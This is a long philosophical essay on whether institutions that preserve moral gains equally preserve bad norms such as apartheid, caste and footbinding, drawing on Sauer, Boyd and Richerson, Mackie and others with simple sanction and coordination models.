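# Content neutrality of institutional moral change: how institutions preserve apartheid and caste as well as reforms

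## Institutions as stores of moral norms

Societies store much of their morality outside people's heads, in statutes, court procedures, official forms, schools and settled customs. These carry rules about who owes what to whom, and people follow most of these rules without working out the reasons for them. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, give the example of a rule that non-residents may not park on a street after eight on weekday evenings. The rule addresses a real conflict between residents and visitors, who could in principle argue every evening over who has the better claim to each space. Instead, visitors read the sign and look for a space elsewhere.

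Some philosophers think moral improvements last because institutions store moral rules. The campaigners against slavery died long ago, and children today are born no kinder than children were then, yet slavery remains illegal. On this view, law and practice preserve the gain, so each generation does not have to win the argument again. The objection, which can be called "content neutrality", is that institutions preserve bad norms in the same way, as they did with apartheid and caste. If so, the theory explains why moral change lasts but not why it should be for the better.

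### Terms

An institution is a lasting system of rules, roles and sanctions, such as a legal code, a court, a school system or a marriage rule. Economists have never agreed on a definition, as Wallis (2019) notes in *Why a Theory of Institutions cannot include both Rules and Norms*. The economist Douglass North defines institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". In *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, the philosopher Brian Garvey (2018) uses the narrower category of legal institutions, which includes law codes, contracts, prisons, courthouses and police forces. He stresses that these exist over and above what people believe or feel. They can keep operating when most people in a state disagree with them.

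An encoded norm is a moral or social rule that people have fixed in law, official categories, procedure, scripture or settled practice. Examples include the parking rule and the legal rule that lets a doctor operate without consent on an unconscious crash victim.

Moral change is any change in a society's moral norms, beliefs or practices, for better or worse, and moral progress is moral change that makes things morally better. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Lily Frank (2019) uses the philosopher Dale Jamieson's minimal definition, which says that progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. His typical cases include respect for animals, the reduction of poverty, and the abolition of war and slavery. Jamieson leaves open which moral theory defines "better", so that people with different theories can use the definition.

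Some standard of progress is still necessary, and it cannot simply be whatever people now accept, because any change that lasted long enough to shape people's opinions would then count as progress to them. In *Moral progress*, their survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) report that several writers avoid this problem by starting from cases that most readers already regard as progress. Critics object that this takes the status quo for granted.

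### Why minds alone cannot hold moral gains

Hanno Sauer gives a detailed version of the storage theory in *Unsocial Sociability*, the seventh chapter of his book *Moral Teleology* (2023). He argues against evolutionary conservatives, who hold that human concern for others evolved in small, competing groups, favours relatives and people who reciprocate, and extends little further. *Butchering Benevolence: Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle* (Sauer 2019) cites some evidence for this limit from experiments on "compassion fade", in which people feel noticeably less compassion for two victims than for one identifiable victim. Conservatives infer from the limit that attempts to keep widening the circle of moral concern will fail.

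The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell had replied that hostility to outsiders is a flexible trait, which people develop under harsh conditions but need not develop under comfortable ones. Sauer thinks this concedes too much, because the societies that most need to include outsiders are poor and violent, and on Buchanan and Powell's own account people there are least able to do so. He wants a kind of progress that can happen before attitudes improve.

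Sauer also doubts that attitudes could preserve a moral gain even where people did acquire them. He relies on situationism, the position in psychology and philosophy that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances and that character traits are too weak to keep it steady. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks. Sauer suspects that a medieval person would respond about the same way as a modern volunteer. He also expects that a modern liberal sent back in time to a bigoted society would soon behave in bigoted ways. These are guesses that nobody can test, but they illustrate his view that the moral difference between the periods lies more in the surroundings than in the people.

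If all sexist beliefs vanished overnight, unequal pay and unequal schooling might well persist, which suggests that structures matter most. Someone who gives priority to individual attitudes can reply that if the structures vanished and the beliefs stayed, people would probably rebuild the structures. Sauer calls this exchange a draw and rests his case for institutions on two further points. First, the standard examples of progress, such as abolition, votes for women and civil rights for minorities, consisted largely of changes in law and public practice. Second, improvements have to build on one another across generations, and individual minds are poorly suited to preserving them because people aren't born with the attitudes of the previous generation. The second point seems stronger, because the first is compatible with reformers' convictions having caused most of the change, and Sauer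 grants that they caused some of it.

### Storage, retrieval and accumulation

A society that wants to keep a moral gain must therefore store it and be able to retrieve it. Sauer models the storage on the "extended mind" hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if it functions as memory. Legal systems, property rights, constitutions, rituals and museums would then store moral knowledge roughly as a notebook stores addresses. Sauer does not insist that minds literally extend into institutions, and the argument does not require it. This caution is prudent because *Norms are relational*, a paper on where norms are located, warns that institutional economists risk diluting the extended-mind idea by using it loosely.

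The store is partly in the mind. Garvey accepts that the power of legal institutions may depend on people's mental states. But an institution does not need the agreement of each person, or even of most. Much of the storage consists of what people expect from one another, as Sauer's examples illustrate. Two people who greet each other do not much care whether they bow or shake hands, so long as both do the same, and once each knows what the other will do, the custom sustains itself. Social norms, in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's sense, depend on more demanding expectations. A person follows such a norm on condition that others follow it and think one ought to. In Sauer's example of foot-binding, a parent binds a daughter's feet because of what other families do and demand, and can stop much more easily when those expectations disappear.

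Children do most of the retrieval. Sauer describes them as moral apprentices, who take in whatever norms are current around them, moral or not. Parents instruct them, but much of the teaching is incidental. Talk about other people is full of praise and blame, and a child who can follow it hears many labelled examples from which to infer the pattern. Children also experiment. They find out which acts bring punishment, which excuses adults accept and how much weight a given justification carries, and they try moralising at others themselves. Sauer takes most of this from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who compares moral learning to learning a craft by practice in a workshop that earlier workers have equipped.

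Moral norms can accumulate if each generation adds to the stock before passing it on. Genes are a slow channel for this because they don't transmit what parents have learned. Social learning is faster because children learn from parents, unrelated elders and each other, so a new norm can spread within a lifetime. Sauer suggests that this may also be why recent moral progress has sped up, as technology has, but he gives no measurement.

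Sauer thinks that people almost never plan the institutions that solve their problems of cooperation. The institutions evolve more or less blindly, and later generations make small repairs. People inside an institution may therefore not know what it is for. Sauer uses the philosopher David Schmidtz's example of the hospital. A surgeon who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save several others might do more good that day, but hospitals could not function if patients had to expect it. The rule against such killing serves its general purpose only if surgeons treat it as binding instead of weighing the consequences in each case. More generally, Sauer argues that an institution seen from outside is a means to some result, while the people who work within it experience its rules as plain duties. This helps the storage theory, because a norm that everyone had to justify afresh before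 obeying it would hardly count as stored.

### Getting round limited altruism

Even if institutions store moral norms, evolutionary conservatives can still object that people too selfish to create a good norm will also be too selfish to keep one. In response, Sauer proposes bypassing, in which a society stops trying to make people more altruistic and instead arranges matters so that their existing motives lead them to do what altruists would do.

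His main case is the market, which in the philosopher Joseph Heath's phrase allows a society to "economize on moral motivation". The argument, taken largely from Heath, starts from Adam Smith's view that people help family and friends, and occasionally a stranger, but soon reach the limit of their benevolence. If cooperation depended on goodwill, it could not grow beyond a modest scale. In a market, a baker who wants an income has to make bread that strangers want, at a price they will pay. Bakers as a group would do better if all of them kept prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest, so competition keeps prices down and customers benefit. Prices also carry information about what is scarce and what people want. Millions of people end up cooperating to produce something as simple as a pen, and none of them needs to care about the person who will write with it.

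Markets remove much of the need for individual morality, but not all of it. They work well only under conditions that never fully hold, such as complete information and the absence of monopoly, so traders have to make up the difference by following some simple moral rules against lying to customers, polluting and fixing prices.

One might also object that markets work by improving people's attitudes, since players from market societies tend to make the fairest offers in experiments where one player divides a sum of money with another. Sauer accepts the finding but argues that trade among strangers did not depend on fair-mindedness, though trade may encourage fairness once it is under way. That order is plausible, but the experiments compare societies and do not establish whether trade or fair-mindedness came first.

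Whether a bypass yields moral progress depends on how moral progress is defined. According to Sauer and colleagues, Buchanan and Powell count an improvement as moral progress only if people bring it about by using or improving their moral powers. On this view, a tyrant's death from cancer is a good thing but not moral progress. Much of what markets achieve would also fail to qualify under this narrow definition, though it would count under Jamieson's broader one.

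Running an institution honestly is itself a form of cooperation, so something must keep the people who run it honest. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a mathematical model in which an institution replaces a hard problem of cooperation with an easier one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the study, *Social leverage effect*, describes a community that needed to protect its forest. Watching everyone who used the forest was difficult, so the community appointed monitors. The monitors might be corrupt, but they were much easier to watch than all the forest's users, and a monitor with a bad reputation could lose both the job and social standing. The wish for a good reputation is a weak motive, but it was enough once the institution relied on it to keep a few monitors honest. The model makes Sauer's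 claim more credible because it explains how people of ordinary selfishness could keep a demanding rule in force.

### Offloading, decay and stored bargains

Frank calls handing over moral work in this way "moral offloading". She writes about technology. Just as a phone calendar spares its owner the work of remembering appointments, she argues, drugs, street lighting that calms a crowd or a dashboard plant that withers when the driver wastes fuel could spare people some of the work of deliberation and willpower. The term fits laws and customs just as well, and Sauer uses the verb "offload" for them. The idea needs the premise that the technologies get morality right. Frank explicitly assumes this for the sake of argument, while acknowledging that one group's moral improvement may be another's decline, so that she can ask whether people lose anything of value when moral struggle disappears.

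Garvey asks what offloading might do to the people who practise it. Evolutionary psychologists hold that humans carry specialised mental mechanisms from the Stone Age for detecting cheats, choosing partners and punishing wrongs. Garvey grants that such mechanisms may have evolved but doubts that they must have survived intact. Cave fish lose their eyes because eyes use energy and bring no benefit in the dark, and legal institutions could have a similar effect on moral mechanisms. A capuchin monkey that receives cucumber while its neighbour gets a grape has only its own anger to rely on, whereas a human victim of crime can leave the matter to the police and the courts, which will sometimes act even without a complaint. Decay could be quick, because a complex mechanism is much easier to break than to build. It might need no genetic change if children develop differently in a world full of laws.

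Garvey calls this a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. His main experimental support comes from the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, who found that people who know which computer folder holds a piece of information remember the folder better and the information worse. That finding concerns memory, and relying on folders is very different from losing indignation. Garvey thinks it unlikely that the inner part of morality has shrunk to just the idea that laws should be obeyed. But if he is even partly right, people who lean on the law for their moral responses may be less able to notice when the law itself is at fault, a drawback of offloading that Sauer does not consider. Garvey also observes that legal systems that permitted slavery usually gave slaves no protection against their masters, and that they stopped slaves from punishing their masters themselves. The institution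 took over this moral work whether or not slaves had any reason to trust it.

A third view is that the store of moral norms is a record of past bargains. Levine and colleagues argue that moral thinking approximates the agreement that the affected people would reach if they could negotiate. Real negotiation takes a lot of effort, so people save the results as rules and reuse them. A good rule has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to be right most of the time. A ban on stealing from one particular woman at one café on one day in May would never be wrong but would be too narrow to be useful, while "Don't do anything!" covers every case and gets many of them badly wrong. Groups then pass their rules on to each new generation of children.

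*Institutions as cached computation for resource-rational negotiation* (2026), a commentary on that article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, extends the idea from small groups to institutions. In computing, a cached result is one that a machine saves to avoid calculating it again. On this view, an institution is an agreement worked out in advance, which spares people from repeating the negotiation. The commentary adds that such agreements can become rigid over time, and that this rigidity creates openings for new negotiation.

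The comparison is useful because a saved result reflects the circumstances in which people settled the question, and those may have changed. It also raises the question of who took part. Levine and colleagues use differences in bargaining power to explain why people give some lives more weight than others, and they admit that one-off bargaining does not predict equal terms where one side has more power. They think bargaining over general rules may do better, since people who do not know which position they will occupy have a reason to want fair rules. People who know their position and expect to stay in it lack that reason. A stored bargain can therefore be unequal, and children will learn it as the way things are done.

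### What the theory leaves open

The storage theory explains durability well. It accounts for gains that outlive the people who won them, and does not need to suppose that human nature has improved. It also explains why many people comply with decent rules that they could not defend if asked, and it predicts that change will be hard to reverse. Sauer compares institutions to a cruise ship with a wide turning circle, and admits that this slowness is why conservative thinkers from Burke onwards have been fond of them.

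Institutions can store bad norms as well as good ones. Foot-binding rested on shared expectations just as handshakes do, and Levine and colleagues cite a result from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson that enforcement can make any pattern of behaviour stable. Sauer acknowledges that people can set up institutions very badly. He follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in contrasting inclusive institutions, which let most people take part and benefit, with extractive ones, which serve a small elite and have been the rule for most of history. He argues separately that institutional change tends towards improvement over time. But the account of storage and retrieval is meant to explain how a society keeps its moral gains, and the same institutions also store its mistakes.

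## What content neutrality claims and how the argument runs

"Institutions preserve bad norms too" can mean several things, and some of them are much easier to defend than others. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions preserve norms by record, sanction, training and routine, and these means work on whatever norm people put in.
2. These means have preserved gravely wrong norms.
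3. Moral progress requires a morally better state of affairs, not only a different or more stable one.
4. So the fact that an institution encodes a norm does not show that the norm is an improvement.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough on their own to refute the claim that every encoded norm is an improvement, because a single encoded norm that left things no better than before is a counterexample. A merely bad norm would not be enough, since a harsh law that replaces a harsher one is an improvement. Premise 1 matters because it explains the counterexamples. If it is true, nothing malfunctioned when institutions encoded apartheid, so a defender of the storage theory can't treat apartheid as a rare malfunction.

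### How far preservation depends on content

The psychology of norms provides much of the support for premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes an influential model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which people are born with mechanisms for learning norms but not with the norms themselves. An acquisition mechanism infers the local rules from other people's behaviour. An execution mechanism stores the rules, detects when they apply, and motivates people to obey them and punish those who break them. In Stich's summary, the acquisition mechanism identifies norms whose violation is typically punished, whether or not those norms are fair. On this model, storing a rule is enough to motivate people to follow it for its own sake. Children in caste societies and egalitarian ones would therefore come to feel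 bound by their local rules for the same reason.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) lists among the basic regularities of human behaviour that norms are "largely arbitrary in content". Different societies have opposing standards that work equally well, and sanctions ranging from prison to frowns and gossip keep those standards in place. The theory sets out to explain these regularities, so the paper is better evidence that researchers take them for granted than independent support for them.

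Two laboratory studies tested sanctions more directly. In an ordinary public goods game, the group does best if everyone pays into a common pot, but each player does better by holding back. Letting players punish one another usually raises contributions. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the returns so that every contribution lost money for both the player and the group. Players who could punish each other still contributed more than those who could not, and their groups ended up poorer. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate to hold back, whether or not punishment was available. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that wasteful contributions also rose when participants could reward one another.

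The players presumably brought with them a rule that contributing is decent, which serves them well elsewhere. The rule was mistaken in this setting rather than wicked, and a laboratory game cannot show that a norm will last for generations. But the experiments do show that sanctions can support a norm regardless of its effect on the group, which fits Boyd and Richerson's result that enforcement can stabilise any behaviour.

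Content probably makes some difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists who compare moral learning to language learning suggest that a few norms may be innate, perhaps rules against incest or intentional harm. If they are right, a rule that demands cruelty conflicts with an innate norm, and an institution will have more trouble keeping it in force. Critics dispute the comparison with language, but the objection to content neutrality doesn't depend on it, since a rule that most people hate needs more policing than one that most people like.

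The reply is that premise 1 requires the means of preservation to work on both good and bad norms, but not necessarily equally well, and it should be worded accordingly. A bad norm can take more resources to maintain and still last for as long as someone will supply them, and the people who benefit from an unjust rule are often willing.

### Gangs and incel forums

Groups with no legal standing use the same means on a small scale. In *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2024), Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd examine American street gangs and the online forums of "incels", mostly young men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. They begin with the view that people remain sensitive to moral reasons partly because others hold them to account. When a boy called Thomas pulls a classmate's hair, the teacher might glare at him, give him a time out and ask how he would feel if she pulled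 his. Thomas learns that hurting people is wrong and starts to feel bad about doing it, and the children watching learn something too. Philosophers call this kind of outside support for thought and feeling "scaffolding".

A gang gives its members the same kind of support for a different morality. Jefferson and colleagues observe that gangs mirror many of society's other institutions. Gangs have leaders, regular meetings, distinct roles, rules with penalties, and rites of passage, which can include a beating when members join and another when they leave. Members learn that violence against a rival gang is acceptable, but the same violence against a fellow member is wrong unless the leaders approve it. They may have to steal for the gang but must not steal from one another.

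Incel forums have fewer of these means. Men seek them out instead of being recruited and often use them anonymously, and most still hear other moral views from parents, schoolmates or colleagues. The forums do have a private vocabulary that sorts people into types, and they offer company. In one survey that Jefferson and colleagues cite, about 70% of incels polled felt they belonged and about 75% felt understood. But in another study, sexist beliefs and poor mental health predicted harm much better than involvement in incel networks. Jefferson and colleagues conclude that gangs do more damage to their members' moral judgement, mainly because gangs take over more of their lives.

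On this account, a group's influence depends heavily on how completely it surrounds its members, which is presumably true of decent communities too. This also suggests why a bad norm might last longer in a state than in a gang. Gang members know that the society around them condemns what they do, and many drift away when they marry or have children. A state that runs the schools, the courts and the police can ensure that its citizens hear far fewer outside views. The comparison with states is an extrapolation, since Jefferson and colleagues rely on existing studies of two small subcultures and do not discuss states.

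Philosophers of mind have reached a similar conclusion about scaffolding in general. *Hostile Scaffolding*, a 4TU.Ethics abstract of work co-written with David Spurrett, defines hostile scaffolding as outside structure that exploits its user for someone else's benefit while depending on the same mental capacities as helpful scaffolding. A casino designed to keep people gambling is an example. Hostile scaffolding harms the person who relies on it, whereas a morally bad norm may harm only outsiders and serve its followers very well. Jefferson and colleagues think gangs harm both outsiders and their own members, who tend to die young.

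### Grave wrongs and the standard of progress

Few people would now deny that apartheid, caste hierarchy and slavery were gravely wrong, or that they lasted for decades or centuries. A more promising objection to premise 2 is that the people who gained from these systems maintained them by force, with police, whips and guns, and that the quieter processes Sauer describes, such as children's learning, may have had little to do with their survival.

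But good norms need force too. Police and courts enforce the ban on slavery, and the storage theory relies on that enforcement to explain why abolition has lasted. A defender who removes coercion from the theory to exclude apartheid must also remove it from the account of abolition, which leaves unexplained much of the durability the theory was meant to explain.

Premise 3 requires a standard of what is morally better. The philosopher Federico Bina argues that any theory of moral progress needs such a standard, a theory of value that justifies it, a way to measure whether a change meets it, and an account of how moral change happens. The storage theory contributes only to the last of these, so it supplies no standard.

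A norm's stability does not show that it works, because a norm can last by serving only the people who are able to enforce it. Sauer and colleagues report a functionalist view, which they associate with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that the function of moral norms is to overcome failures of altruism and that norms improve as they do this better. Slave law lasted without doing this. It kept order on plantations, but that order rested on one group's refusal to care what happened to another, so the law protected a failure of altruism.

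Bina also argues that people can apply premise 3 without first knowing what a perfect society would be like. Bina uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which learning that the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Similarly, a person can judge that abolition was an improvement by comparing a society with slavery to one without it. Bina's own standard is whether people gain agency and autonomy. Others prefer welfare or equality, and slavery fails by any of these standards.

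### Progress as lower regret

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) defines progress mathematically, in a way that makes the need for a standard explicit. It treats moral reasoning as a computation by agents with limited time, information and computing power. Such an agent has to decide how finely to distinguish the affected parties and their relationships (breadth) and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences (depth). Both take effort, and the total cannot exceed a budget, *B*.

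Kanwal and colleagues compare this agent with an ideal one that has no such limits. Let *M\** be the true moral value of a course of action, counting all its consequences but giving later ones less weight. In a situation ω, the regret of a strategy ρ is the value that it loses by comparison with the ideal:

R(ω; ρ, B) = M\*(best action in ω) − M\*(action that ρ selects in ω)

Expected regret is this loss averaged over all possible situations, weighted by their probability. A new strategy counts as moral progress over an old one if it has lower expected regret with the same budget and the same range of situations.

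The worked example is a network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" through whom polarisation spreads from one pair to the other. A content moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Sanctioning all three looks better to a moderator who looks only two steps ahead, because it reduces the spread at once. But it also makes the connector resentful, and that resentment gradually spreads through the whole network. In the long run, sanctioning only the extremists has a value of −0.634, compared with −0.955 for sanctioning all three. The moderator who looks two steps ahead therefore incurs a regret of about 0.32, while one who looks ten steps ahead correctly sanctions only the extremists.

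Now suppose the moderator's categories put the extremists and the connector in one class, and the moderator must treat everyone in a class the same way. The moderator can no longer sanction the extremists alone, and the regret stays at about 0.32 however far ahead the moderator looks.

Kanwal and colleagues do not apply this result to law, but it has a fairly direct consequence for stored norms. A stored rule saves effort partly by fixing categories in advance. If those categories group together people who differ in ways that matter, the rule can save effort and still raise expected regret. For example, a rule that bars a whole group from a trade because some of its members lack the training saves officials from examining applicants, but it also excludes the group's competent members. Conscientious officials cannot fix this by thinking harder about how to apply the rule, because the category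 has already removed the better option.

Kanwal and colleagues also recognise a longer-term kind of progress, in which cultural, institutional or technological change expands what agents can work out. An institution that saves effort could contribute to this, but only if people use the saved effort to find better answers. A society that has stopped thinking about a question may not do that.

The definition is also limited because it measures regret against a fixed moral objective, and Kanwal and colleagues explicitly decline to argue for any particular values. If an official took white supremacy as the objective, a more accurate way of classifying people by race that took less effort could count as progress by the same formula. This absurd result comes from the objective, which the formula takes as given. Apartheid and caste also lumped people together, made distinctions that should not have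 mattered, and gave some people's welfare less weight. In the model, an unnecessary distinction only wastes effort because the planner can ignore it, whereas officials under apartheid had to act on it.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion that encoding does not show a norm to be an improvement has at least three readings:

- **No guarantee:** an encoded norm may be bad.
- **No evidence:** learning that an institution encodes a norm should not change anyone's estimate of whether the norm is good.
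- **No tendency:** no kind of institution favours good norms over bad ones, or bad over good.

The premises support only the "no guarantee" claim, which a single bad encoded norm is enough to prove. The "no evidence" claim is about proportions, and a list of terrible laws cannot establish a proportion without a count of the good ones. The "no tendency" claim covers every kind of institution, so it would be false if even one kind were biased in either direction.

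Simple arithmetic shows what the "no evidence" reading would require. Suppose people propose 100 norms, 60 good and 40 bad. These figures are invented, since nobody has such a count.

| Share of proposals that institutions encode | Good norms encoded | Bad norms encoded | Good share of encoded norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of good, 50% of bad | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 60% of good, 30% of bad | 36 | 12 | 75% |
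| 30% of good, 60% of bad | 18 | 24 | 43% |

If 60% of proposed norms are good and institutions encode good and bad proposals at the same rate, 60% of encoded norms are good too, and encoding is no evidence of a norm's quality. If institutions encode good proposals at twice the rate of bad ones, the odds that an encoded norm is good double from 3:2 to 3:1, and the share of good norms rises to 75%. In general, the odds that an encoded norm is good equal the odds for a proposal multiplied by the ratio of the two encoding rates. Encoding is therefore no evidence only if that ratio is exactly 1, which is very unlikely. It is probably evidence of something, but without knowing the ratio we can't tell whether it counts for or against a norm.

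These rates describe how norms enter an institution, while Premise 1 is mainly about how institutions retain them. An institution could retain good and bad norms equally well and still contain mostly good or mostly bad ones because of which norms it lets in.

The way norms enter institutions is unlikely to be neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conformity bias, which leads people to adopt what most others in their community do, and a prestige bias, which leads them to copy the successful and high-ranking. Both give an advantage to norms that are already common or that powerful people favour, whether or not those norms are good. Even fewer people control which norms become law, and much depends on who they are. A parliament that answers to everyone under its laws will probably pass fewer laws that ruin some of them than a parliament that answers only to one race.

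Retention need not be neutral either, and even a small bias would compound over generations. The table has 36 good and 12 bad norms, so the good share starts at 75%, and it stays there if each generation keeps 90% of both. If each generation keeps 90% of the good norms but only 80% of the bad ones, the good share rises to about 84% after five generations and 91% after ten. With those two rates reversed, it falls to 48% after ten, erasing the advantage that good norms gained at entry. Sauer and colleagues report that some philosophers believe retention favours good norms, because injustice causes instability and unjust structures are harder to sustain. Premises 1 to 3 do not rule this out.

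Even if 75% of encoded norms were good, that would offer limited reassurance. A quarter would still be bad, and the fact that they were encoded would not help anyone identify them. The count also gives every norm the same weight, although one law permitting slavery outweighs many sensible parking rules. The proportion matters most when little else is known about a norm. Someone who can see that a rule allows the sale of children does not need statistics about rules in general. But if nobody can now explain a hospital procedure, the institution's good record would be a reason to hesitate before abolishing it.

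### Relativism and free-speech law

Content neutrality is different from moral relativism, although both draw on the variety of human norms. Sauer and colleagues describe cultural relativists as thinking that people can evaluate right and wrong only by reference to a specific culture, and that it therefore makes no sense to speak of moral progress. The argument for content neutrality depends on judgements that these relativists reject, because accepting premise 2 means condemning norms that the institutions of the time approved. Adopting relativism would not help defend the storage theory, because there would then be no moral progress for the theory to explain.

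Leibo and colleagues claim that opposed norms can be equally functional. This does not imply relativism, because two norms can be equally good at coordinating behaviour without being equally just. The argument requires only a standard that does more than repeat current opinion, not moral facts that exist independently of what anyone thinks.

Jefferson and colleagues address the relativist objection that gang members respond to different moral reasons, rather than failing to respond to the right ones. They concede that the people who judge gangs may have mistaken values themselves, but reply that nobody can hold others responsible without being committed to some values. They add that gang morality is inconsistent because it treats violence as wrong within the group but not against outsiders. The inconsistency argument also applies to a state that guarantees liberty to only one race. It is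 weaker against someone who sincerely believes that the difference in treatment is justified, and the defenders of apartheid and caste had lengthy justifications for it.

The history of wrongs encoded in institutions gives some reason to be modest about present moral views. Sauer and colleagues mention the worry that if people were deeply wrong about morality in the past, they may be deeply wrong now. Whether this creates a duty to examine inherited norms is a further question.

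American free-speech law also uses the term "content neutral", to describe regulations that apply regardless of what a speaker says, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. That kind of neutrality is a merit in a law. In the argument about institutions, neutrality concerns how laws and customs last, and the means that make them last could also preserve a law that silenced only one side of a debate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "content-independent" reasons are a separate idea, about how a law can give people a reason to act whatever it tells them to do.

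## How an encoded norm stays in place

Premise 1 depends on how people keep a norm going. Punishment, expectations, silence, sunk investment, teaching and moral feeling all help to preserve norms, and for the most part they work for bad norms as well as good ones. A norm's content makes a difference at a few points, but whom the norm burdens and whom it benefits usually matter more.

### Sanctions

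Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that enforcement can stabilise any behaviour. They wanted to explain why people cooperate in large groups. In earlier models, people responded to a cheat by withdrawing their own cooperation, which in a large group also hurts everyone who behaved well. Boyd and Richerson let members punish only the cheat, and found that cooperation could then be stable if the punishment was severe enough. The same result held for any behaviour that leaves the individual worse off, whether or not it benefits the group.

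A simplified version shows why. A self-interested person complies with a norm when

q × s > c

where *q* is the chance of punishment for breaking the norm, *s* is the size of the punishment and *c* is the cost of complying. If complying costs 2 and the penalty is 5, people comply when the chance of punishment is above 40%. The norm's effect on the group does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a group has 101 members, and each member who complies gives every other member 0.1 under a helpful norm, or costs every other member 0.1 under a harmful one. Each member's total is then:

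| | Helpful norm | Harmful norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody complies and nobody punishes | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone complies | +8 | −12 |
| One member breaks the norm and is certain to be punished | +5 | −15 |

A member who breaks either norm ends up 3 worse off than those who comply. Everyone would gain if the whole group dropped the harmful norm, but nobody gains by dropping it alone.

If the cost of complying rises from 2 to 4, the threshold doubles to 80%, so a painful norm needs much more reliable enforcement. The formula uses the cost to the person who has to comply, which is a poor guide to whether a norm is just. A law against slavery costs slaveholders a fortune, while insiders lose almost nothing by obeying a rule that keeps outsiders off the best land.

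Someone also has to punish violators, which takes time and risks revenge. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishing cheats benefits everyone, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers. If people copy whoever does best, punishers become rare and cooperation then fails. Members have the same incentive to leave the punishing to others when the norm is harmful, although punishment then harms everyone.

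Boyd and Richerson propose that members also punish those who fail to punish. By the same formula, if punishing sets a member back 1 unit and shirkers also face a penalty of 5, members will punish when the chance of being penalized for shirking is above 20%. Those who let shirkers off would then seem to need punishing too, and so on without end, but Henrich and Boyd argue that the regress is manageable because each round is needed less often than the one before. Where nearly everyone complies, there are few offenders to punish and even fewer shirkers. The advantage of shirking soon becomes so small that a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs it, and people can copy a majority that enforces a cruel rule as easily as one that enforces a kind rule.

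Institutions shorten the regress by paying a few people, such as the forest monitors, to punish rule-breakers. These few are easier to watch than everyone else. Enforcement can also work without paid staff. In the economist George Akerlof's model of caste, people shun both rule-breakers and anyone who deals with them.

These models show that a harmful norm can remain stable once it is common. They do not show how it became common or how many such norms real societies have, and competition between groups may eliminate some of the most ruinous ones. But Premise 1 requires only that harmful norms can be stable, and the laboratory games in which players punished each other into wasteful contributions suggest that they can be.

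### Mutual expectations

Some norms need little deliberate punishment because anyone who departs from them alone does badly anyway. Mackie (1996) analyses Chinese footbinding as a norm of this kind in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. The practice lasted about a thousand years, and in 1835 it affected 50% to 80% of women, depending on the place.

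Some parents thought footbinding useless but did it anyway, because they believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a proper husband. Mackie uses the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of coordination to explain why they continued. Suppose two families have children who might marry. Using invented numbers, each family gets a payoff of 2 if both accept natural feet, 1 if both insist on bound feet, and 0 if they disagree and the marriage falls through. Both would prefer natural feet, but if every other family insists on binding, a family that stops alone goes from 1 to 0. Binding and not binding are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. A society can therefore remain at the worse one indefinitely.

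This account helps explain why China's Manchu rulers failed to abolish footbinding in 1665, despite threatening severe penalties, and why another edict failed in 1847. A parent who obeyed the edict still had to marry off a daughter in a society that expected bound feet. Families' expectations of one another had more influence than the sanctions the state was able to apply.

Missionaries found a better way to end footbinding in 1874, when they started a society for converts who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons was essential because it guaranteed that girls with natural feet would have potential husbands. In Mackie's model, a certain minimum number of families would be better off abandoning the practice together, even though their children would have fewer possible partners. Beyond a tipping point, which is usually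 higher than this minimum, every remaining family does better by joining them. An association that has reached the minimum can recruit more members, and it can lower the tipping point by persuading outsiders that bound feet are worse than they thought. Once the number of pledged families exceeds the tipping point, the rest follow.

The reformers who opposed footbinding told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, explained the harm, and organised pledges on a large scale. A Chinese society with headquarters in Shanghai from 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, put the share of women with bound feet at 99% for 1889, 94% for 1899 and zero for 1919.

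The anthropologist Hill Gates disputes how much the societies contributed. Hardly anyone in her survey recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding. She argues that the practice declined because cheap factory goods replaced the textiles and other products that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replies that the two explanations are compatible, and that the societies may have influenced villagers indirectly through the elite. The Tinghsien figures cannot settle this, since they show when footbinding collapsed but not why. Later events in Senegal provide some support for the pledge method. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers there had come up with a pledge against female genital mutilation without knowing of his article. The pledge had succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and nearby villages were drafting their own.

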